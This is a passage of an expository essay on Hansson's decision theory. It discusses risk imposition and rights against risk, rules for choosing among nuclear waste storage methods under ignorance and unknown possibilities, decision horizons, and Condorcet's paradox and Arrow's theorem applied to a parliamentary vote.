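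The 2010 argument about risk imposition is the better supported of the two, because examples such as the brick and the gas leak directly support it. On combined effects, a defender of the matrix can fairly reply that each cigarette slightly raises the chance of disease, and that this increase can be included in its row. This works when the increase can be estimated. Hansson asks what we should do when it can't, and he thinks we still have a reason not to smoke.

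### A right not to be exposed to risk

Traditional moral theories do not easily fill this gap. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how probable a rights-violating harm must be before risking it also violates the person's rights. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive in a town where other people live. A fixed threshold avoids this, but Nozick thought it fit poorly with a tradition in which stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the same problem for the view that killing an innocent person is always wrong, since many ordinary acts carry a tiny risk of killing someone innocent.

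Hansson proposes to start from a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions, and then to ask when something overrides it. He builds up his answer by correcting one rule after another:

1. Suppose that a risk is acceptable whenever somebody's greater benefit outweighs it. Then we may endanger one person for another's gain.
2. Suppose instead that the benefit must go to the person at risk. Then she can forbid strangers to drive, since their trips are of no use to her.
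3. Drivers can exchange risks, each allowing the others to drive in return for being allowed to drive. But this covers only people who impose the same risk on one another.
4. A wider exchange lets someone live near a factory whose product she does not use, while others live near the factory that makes what she does use. The whole system of risk-taking must work to her advantage. But a society could meet this condition while giving one class all the dangerous jobs, if that class is slightly better off than it would be outside society.
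5. Hansson therefore adds that the system must be equitable, so that she gets a fair share of its advantages.

He calls the last rule preliminary. It requires anyone who wants to impose a risk on a particular person to justify exposing her, and showing that total benefits exceed total risks is not enough.

The rule does not settle the gas leak, because both options expose people who have this right. It also matters when we ask whether a system benefits someone. Before anyone knows who the repairman will be, each of the 10,001 people would have about a 0.00009 chance of dying under a policy of sending him and about a 0.001 chance under a policy of releasing the gas, so the first policy would be about eleven times safer for everyone. The economist John Harsanyi judged social arrangements this way, by imagining that people choose them with an equal chance of ending up in any position. Hansson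 replies that real risks are not like this imagined ignorance; the repairman knows that he is the one who would go in.

That reply is reasonable for a person whose job has always involved this danger. It is less convincing if the town had chosen its repairman the day before, in a lottery everyone had agreed to. Hansson would then have to explain whether, under his rule, the lottery's fairness still counts on the day of the leak.

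### Can unfairness be part of the outcome?

A decision theorist can also answer that the gas leak only shows we have described the outcomes too narrowly. If each death counts as −1, and sending a man to a probable death subtracts a further k for unfairness, then sending him has an expected utility of −0.9 − k and releasing the gas has −10. Refusing to send him therefore maximises expected utility if k is above 9.1. In the encyclopedia version, k need only be above 0.1. The conflict with expected utility then disappears, though Tversky's warning applies, because a value of k chosen to fit the verdict does not explain it.

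Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, argue that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of ethical theories that do not judge acts only by their consequences. Other versions fit less easily, so the framework is not exclusively consequentialist, but it is not necessarily neutral. They also ask whether a model can give the right answers but still omit or misrepresent a person's moral reasons. A manager who decides not to send the repairman because the repairman has a right to refuse is not thinking that infringing this right is as bad as 9.1 deaths.

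Hansson accepts that outcomes can include intentions and infringed rights, but argues that they still leave out what is wrong with taking the risk itself, because that is not a property of any possible outcome. If the careless thrower's brick hits nobody, the outcome is a brick on an empty pavement, which does not include the wrong of having put people at risk.

This answer fails if an outcome includes how it came about. In *Duty and Doubt*, Seth Lazar treats outcomes as full descriptions of the world, including its history and the act itself. The outcome of throwing a brick without looking then includes the careless throw, so we can count it as worse even if the brick lands on an empty pavement. Lazar gives the example of a soldier who kills an innocent person. In his view, the more likely it was when the soldier acted that the victim was innocent, the more wrong the killing is, because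 taking a greater risk of wronging someone shows that person greater disrespect. He includes this added wrongness in the utility of the outcome and still weights utilities by their probabilities in the usual way.

But utilities that include such wrongs depend on probabilities. The unfairness to the repairman would be far smaller if his chance of dying were 0.001, so we cannot set k without knowing that his chance is 0.9. We therefore cannot first use ethics to value the outcomes under certainty and then apply decision theory to them, which was Hansson's main complaint. Lazar agrees, arguing that we have firm moral judgements about risky acts, so anyone who extends ethics to such acts is doing moral philosophy.

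Lazar keeps less of decision theory than this may suggest. He rejects the long-run argument because he thinks good results in the long run do not justify breaking a moral constraint now. He also rejects the rule that one must always choose the best option. Lazar thinks a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from ten people and towards two others. If the bystander can stop only one of two trolleys, he may save his son rather than ten strangers. But he may not save his son by turning a trolley towards two people. These verdicts clash on a single scale, because if saving ten outweighs killing two, and saving his son outweighs saving ten, then saving his son should outweigh killing two.

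He removes the clash by separating a reason's power to justify an act from its power to require one. Saving ten people can justify killing two, but it cannot require a father to let his son die. The duty not to kill two people can require that of him. This distinction matters for the gas leak if the repairman makes the decision himself. A maximising rule that counts all lives equally requires him to go in. On a view like Lazar's, saving about ten neighbours could justify the sacrifice without requiring it of him. In *Axiological absolutism and risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) use orthodox expected utility theory to defend the view that no number of mild headaches outweighs a life, which critics had thought unworkable under risk.

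Other philosophers accept Hansson's criticism of the division of labour but doubt that it counts equally against every moral theory. Erman and Möller (2018), in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*, give the example of classical hedonism, on which the right act is the one that actually produces the most wellbeing, regardless of probabilities. Hansson had already objected to such standards with the case of an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced before a very heavy transport, despite a 50 per cent chance of collapse. If the bridge holds, such a standard makes her decision right, but it could not have guided her beforehand. Erman and Möller reply that it is controversial whether a moral theory has to guide action at all.

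Philosophers are still looking for a workable right against risk. Earlier writers concentrated on the nature of rights, while Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, looks for the solution in the nature of risk, which he thinks we can understand in two different ways. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, says that writers on acceptable risk have neglected uncertainty about which moral theory is true. He considers a rule that weights each theory's evaluation by the probability that the theory is true, which would bring expected values back into the choice between the repairman and his neighbours.

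## How to store nuclear waste when options, outcomes and votes are unsettled

While the gas leak example had exact probabilities, Hansson uses nuclear waste in three chapters to show what happens when nobody knows the probabilities, when the list of options may be incomplete, and when the people deciding disagree.

### Three rules, three answers

Suppose that three methods of storing the waste are available. The rock around the store may stay stable, a geological catastrophe may disturb it, or people may break in. (For simplicity, Hansson assumes that the last two cannot both happen.) The table gives his utilities, which might reflect how much radiation people would receive, and picks out the worst and the best for each method:

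| | Stable rock | Geological catastrophe | Human intrusion | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | −1 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −1 |
| Method 2 | 0 | −700 | −900 | −900 | 0 |
| Method 3 | −20 | −50 | −110 | −110 | −20 |

Nobody knows how likely any of the three states is, so this is a decision under ignorance. One rule for such decisions, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is method 1. Method 2 has the best possible outcome, so it is the choice under the maximax rule.

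Savage proposed a third rule, minimax regret, in 1951. It compares each outcome with the best that any option would have achieved in the same state. If the rock stays stable, method 2 would have been best, so someone who chose method 3 has a regret of 20. The regrets are:

| | Stable rock | Geological catastrophe | Human intrusion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
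| Method 2 | 0 | 650 | 800 | 800 |
| Method 3 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Minimax regret keeps the largest regret as small as possible, which favours method 3. Both maximin and minimax regret are rules for cautious people, but maximin guards against the worst outcome, while minimax regret guards against losing more than necessary. Method 1's worst outcome is 10 units better than method 3's, but in a geological catastrophe method 1 would unnecessarily lose 50 units, a loss that method 3 avoids.

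John von Neumann first proposed maximin as a strategy against an intelligent opponent, who can be expected to aim for the outcome we like least. That makes it less natural for geology, since an earthquake does not look for the weakest store. A milder rule is the optimism-pessimism index, usually credited to Leonid Hurwicz, which gives each option the score

α × (worst utility) + (1 − α) × (best utility)

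where α, between 0 and 1, is the decision-maker's degree of pessimism. Method 1 scores −1 − 99α, method 2 scores −900α and method 3 scores −20 − 90α. Method 2 wins if α is below 1/801, and method 1 wins if it is above. Method 3 never wins, because its one advantage is the −50 in a geological catastrophe, and the index ignores every outcome between an option's best and its worst.

Another approach is to turn ignorance into risk. According to Jacques Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, we should give states equal probabilities if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. If each of the three states has a probability of 1/3, the three methods have expected utilities of −67, −533 and −60, so method 3 is best. But if someone divides stable rock into dry, damp and wet rock, with the same utilities for each, there are five states with a probability of 1/5 each. Method 1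 then has a higher expected utility than method 3 (−40.6 compared with −44), although nothing about the store has changed. Hansson considers this arbitrariness an unsolved problem.

Planners are unlikely to be this ignorant about a real site, since they would look for rock that they expect to stay stable. If catastrophe and intrusion each have a probability of 1 per cent, the three methods have expected utilities of −2.98, −16 and −21.2. Method 3, the minimax regret choice, is then the worst. It can have the highest expected utility only if the probability of a geological catastrophe is above 1/6. Anyone who has even a rough idea that the catastrophe is unlikely would do better to use a rule for partly known probabilities than to ignore what they know.

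### Consequences that nobody has thought of

The table is also complete only if nothing else can happen to the store. When the list of consequences may be incomplete, Hansson calls the problem one of "unknown possibilities." The builders of the first nuclear bomb worried that it might start a reaction throughout the atmosphere. Their calculations convinced them it would not, but no calculation could have ruled out a catastrophe they had failed to imagine.

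Acting on every such worry would be a mistake. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned against producing polywater, a supposed new form of water, because it might convert all the water on Earth and end life. Researchers soon showed that polywater does not exist. If they had heeded the warning, they would not have repeated the experiments, and we might still believe in it. One can also imagine a chain of events leading from almost any act to disaster, even from a rise in officials' pensions to nuclear war.

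Ignoring all such worries would also be a mistake. Hansson imagines a proposal to introduce a genetically altered earthworm that would displace the common one and aerate the soil better. Even if biologists could answer every specific concern, such as erosion or disease, he thinks one could reasonably reject the proposal because the worm might do harm in a way nobody has thought of.

He offers four factors for deciding when unknown possibilities matter:

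1. **Asymmetry.** One option must involve more of this uncertainty than another. Raising pensions might somehow lead to war, but so might not raising them.
2. **Novelty.** Unknown possibilities come mainly from new and untested things. Physicists dismissed the fear that a new particle accelerator might create matter that swallows the Earth, because particles with at least as much energy already arrive from space.
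3. **Limits in space and time.** An effect that cannot spread or last leaves less room for surprises.
4. **Interference with complex systems in balance.** People may be unable to restore an ecosystem, the atmosphere or an economy after a major disturbance.

The first factor is necessary but not sufficient. When the uncertainty is serious, Hansson advises avoiding the options that have more of it, which often means leaving a poorly understood system alone.

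The checklist doesn't weight its factors, and Hansson says we should not expect exact criteria. It works well for the earthworm, which is new, could spread without limit and would alter an ecosystem, and for the pensions, which fail the first test. It is harder to apply to nuclear waste. A store confines the waste to one place, but must do so for longer than any institution has lasted. It is also unclear whether burying the waste has more unknown possibilities than leaving it above ground. Two people could agree about each factor and still disagree about what to do with the waste.

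A more serious difficulty is that the checklist would have supported the warning about polywater. The substance was new, nothing seemed to limit its spread, it threatened every ecosystem, and the danger came only from making it. To dismiss the warning, someone would have needed an argument like the one about accelerators, that the same process had already occurred in nature without harm. The checklist includes looking for such an argument but sets no limit on how long to wait for one.

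Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, added two tests for arguments from a mere possibility, using nanotechnology as his example. The first is whether the same option could just as plausibly have an opposite effect. Insect-sized flying robots might be used as weapons, but might also gather intelligence that helps prevent wars. The second is whether the harm is just as plausible without the option. Critics feared a "nano divide" between people with and without access to the technology, but any useful new technology could create such a gap.

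The second test makes the asymmetry condition easier to apply. The objection that a buried store might fail in some way nobody has foreseen does not pass, because a store above ground might too. A critic would have to say how burial differs, for example that engineers would find it harder to notice and repair a failure.

The waste already exists, so nobody can avoid its unknown possibilities altogether. Engineers deal with unforeseen events partly by adding barriers, so that a later one may hold if an earlier one fails. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, Hansson warns that this depends on the barriers being independent. Three safety valves that each fail one time in 1,000 do not have a combined failure rate of one in a billion if a single fire can destroy them all.

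### Unfinished options and rival horizons

The best way to dispose of the waste may be one that somebody invents the year after a government has buried it. Hansson distinguishes three ways to act when the list of options is unfinished. Closure means choosing from the known methods and treating the matter as settled. Active postponement means keeping the waste in temporary storage while looking for something better. Semi-closure means using a known method now, but in such a way that people can retrieve the waste later, and continuing to search. Several considerations bear on the choice:

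| Consideration | Speaks against |
|---|---|
| All the known options have serious drawbacks | Closure |
| The problem gets worse with time | Active postponement |
| The best reversible option is much worse than the best option overall | Semi-closure |
| Searching for new options is costly | Active postponement and semi-closure |
| The promised search may never happen | Active postponement above all, but also semi-closure |

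The risk of human intrusion may count heavily against semi-closure, which otherwise looks like an attractive compromise for storing nuclear waste. A store that engineers can reopen is probably also easier for intruders to open, which would make the outcome worse if they tried.

An incomplete list of options can also change which one minimax regret selects. Suppose someone adds a fourth method with utilities of −300, −300 and −40. It would be a terrible choice in the first two states, but it has the highest utility under human intrusion, so regret in that state is now measured against it. The largest regret becomes 60 for method 1 and 70 for method 3, and the rule switches from method 3 to method 1. The choice therefore depends on whether anyone has thought of a method that the rule itself rejects.

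People may also disagree about what the decision is. Hansson finds four "decision horizons" in the public debate:

- **Waste disposal:** given our reactors, how should we dispose of the waste safely?
- **Energy production:** given how we distribute and consume energy, how should we produce it?
- **Energy system:** given the rest of society, how should we produce, distribute and consume energy?
- **Social system:** how should we organise society?

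Waste experts tend to prefer the first horizon, the nuclear industry the second, and environmentalists generally one of the last two. Hansson thinks all four are compatible with rational decision-making. Narrow horizons suit defenders of the status quo because they leave no room for radical change, and decision analysts because they are easier to model mathematically. A wide horizon is easier to defend because it can reveal better options. For example, saving energy may turn out to be better than any way of producing more. But wide horizons are harder for people to think through.

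Hansson's rule of thumb is to divide the problem into parts if all parties can agree on the division, and otherwise to use the narrowest horizon that includes everyone's. For nuclear waste, he suggests that environmentalists should accept that the existing waste has to be stored, and that the industry should accept that the waste is a legitimate argument in debates about energy and society.

The rule favours whoever wants the widest horizon. Each of the four questions leaves more open than the one before, so the narrowest horizon that includes them all is that of the fourth. A party that wants to debate the organisation of society can get its way by rejecting every proposed division. Parliament could not then decide what to do with the waste until it had settled that debate, which no parliament is likely to do. Hansson could reply that such a party is being unreasonable, but his criterion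 for a good division is that everyone accepts it, reasonable or not.

Hansson's *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996) brought these problems into one scheme, which covers unclear options, unknown consequences, doubt about whether to rely on experts, and doubt about how to value the outcomes. His *Scopes, Options, and Horizons* (2018) lists ten things that people have to settle when structuring a decision, including who decides, when, and by what criteria. In their introduction to the journal issue in which it appeared, Erman and Möller explain that Hansson now separates a decision's scope (the issues it covers) from its horizon (the consequences and other aspects of the outcomes that people take into account). In these terms, the four waste horizons differ mainly in scope.

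The 2018 paper also concludes, more strongly than the textbook, that nobody can structure a decision in an ethically neutral way. If that is right, ethical questions arise before anyone has written down an outcome to evaluate. *Risk Analysis under Structural Uncertainty* (Hansson, 2018) extended the discussion to safety management, where people often begin without knowing which issues they will decide.

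### A vote with no stable winner

In the last chapter, Hansson puts the waste before a parliament with three proposals. The nuclear industry has one that it considers safe enough. Independent scientists have another with several more barriers, at several times the cost. The third is to postpone the decision and study the matter further. Three factions of about equal size rank the proposals as follows:

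| Faction | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Industry proposal | Postponement | Expensive solution |
| Ethicists | Expensive solution | Industry proposal | Postponement |
| Environmentalists | Postponement | Expensive solution | Industry proposal |

The ethicists want to solve the problem now instead of leaving it to later generations, and the environmentalists do not trust even the expensive solution. Each group's ranking is reasonable. But a majority prefers the expensive solution to the industry proposal (ethicists and environmentalists), postponement to the expensive solution (economists and environmentalists), and the industry proposal to postponement (economists and ethicists). Whatever parliament chooses, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

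If parliament votes on two proposals at a time, the order determines the result. If it first compares the industry proposal with postponement, the industry proposal wins, then loses to the expensive solution. If it instead starts with the industry proposal and the expensive solution, postponement wins the second vote. Whichever proposal is introduced last wins, so a chairman who sets the order can choose the outcome.

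This assumes that everyone votes sincerely. In the first voting order, the economists can foresee that their worst option will win. If they vote for postponement in the first round, postponement beats the industry proposal in that round and the expensive solution in the next, so they get their second choice.

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other procedure could avoid such trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern statement of his answer. If there are at least three alternatives, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a social one can meet all of these conditions:

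- **Unrestricted domain:** it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the social ranking is always complete and transitive, though it may contain ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever the others prefer.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if nobody's preference between x and y changes, neither does the social ranking of x and y.

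Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. Hansson says that "cyclicity cannot be avoided" if a rule satisfies four criteria, which he doesn't name but which are presumably all the conditions except social ordering. This claim is too strong. Arrow proved that such a rule cannot always give a complete and transitive ranking, but a ranking can be intransitive without containing a cycle of strict preferences.

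For example, parliament could rank one proposal above another only when every faction prefers it, and otherwise count them as equally good. If the environmentalists lose their seats, the industry proposal ranks above postponement because both remaining factions prefer it. The two factions disagree about how the expensive solution compares with each of these, so it counts as equal to both. Indifference is then not transitive, as with Hansson's cups of coffee, but the ranking has no cycle.

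Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that a procedure can meet Arrow's other conditions if only strict preference has to be transitive. Allan Gibbard then showed that every such procedure creates an oligarchy, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree and in which each member can veto a strict preference that goes against their own. Under the unanimity rule, everybody belongs to this group. With all three factions back in parliament, they don't unanimously rank any proposal above another, so all three proposals tie. This avoids the cycle but leaves parliament without a decision on the waste.

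Hansson writes that almost all of the more important results in the theory of group decisions are negative. According to *Social Choice Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists now look beyond the negative reading of Arrow's theorem and study what is possible when they relax its assumptions.

One established solution is to stop requiring the procedure to handle every combination of rankings. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting gives a complete and transitive ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are "single-peaked". Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along one line so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The middle voter's favourite then wins.

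Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no such line exists for preferences like those of the three factions. With three options, the one in the middle of the line cannot be anyone's last choice, but here each proposal is some faction's last choice. If the economists ranked the expensive solution second instead of last, the line could run from the industry proposal through the expensive solution to postponement, and the expensive solution would then beat both others.

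Some political theorists hope that discussion before a vote can bring preferences closer to this pattern, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that it sometimes does. In this parliament, the factions would first have to agree on what the line measures. The ethicists' and environmentalists' preferences both fit a line from the least cautious proposal to the most cautious. The economists' preferences do not, but theirs and the ethicists' both fit a line from the cheapest proposal to the most expensive, if postponement is the cheapest. The cycle arises because no single line fits all three factions' preferences.
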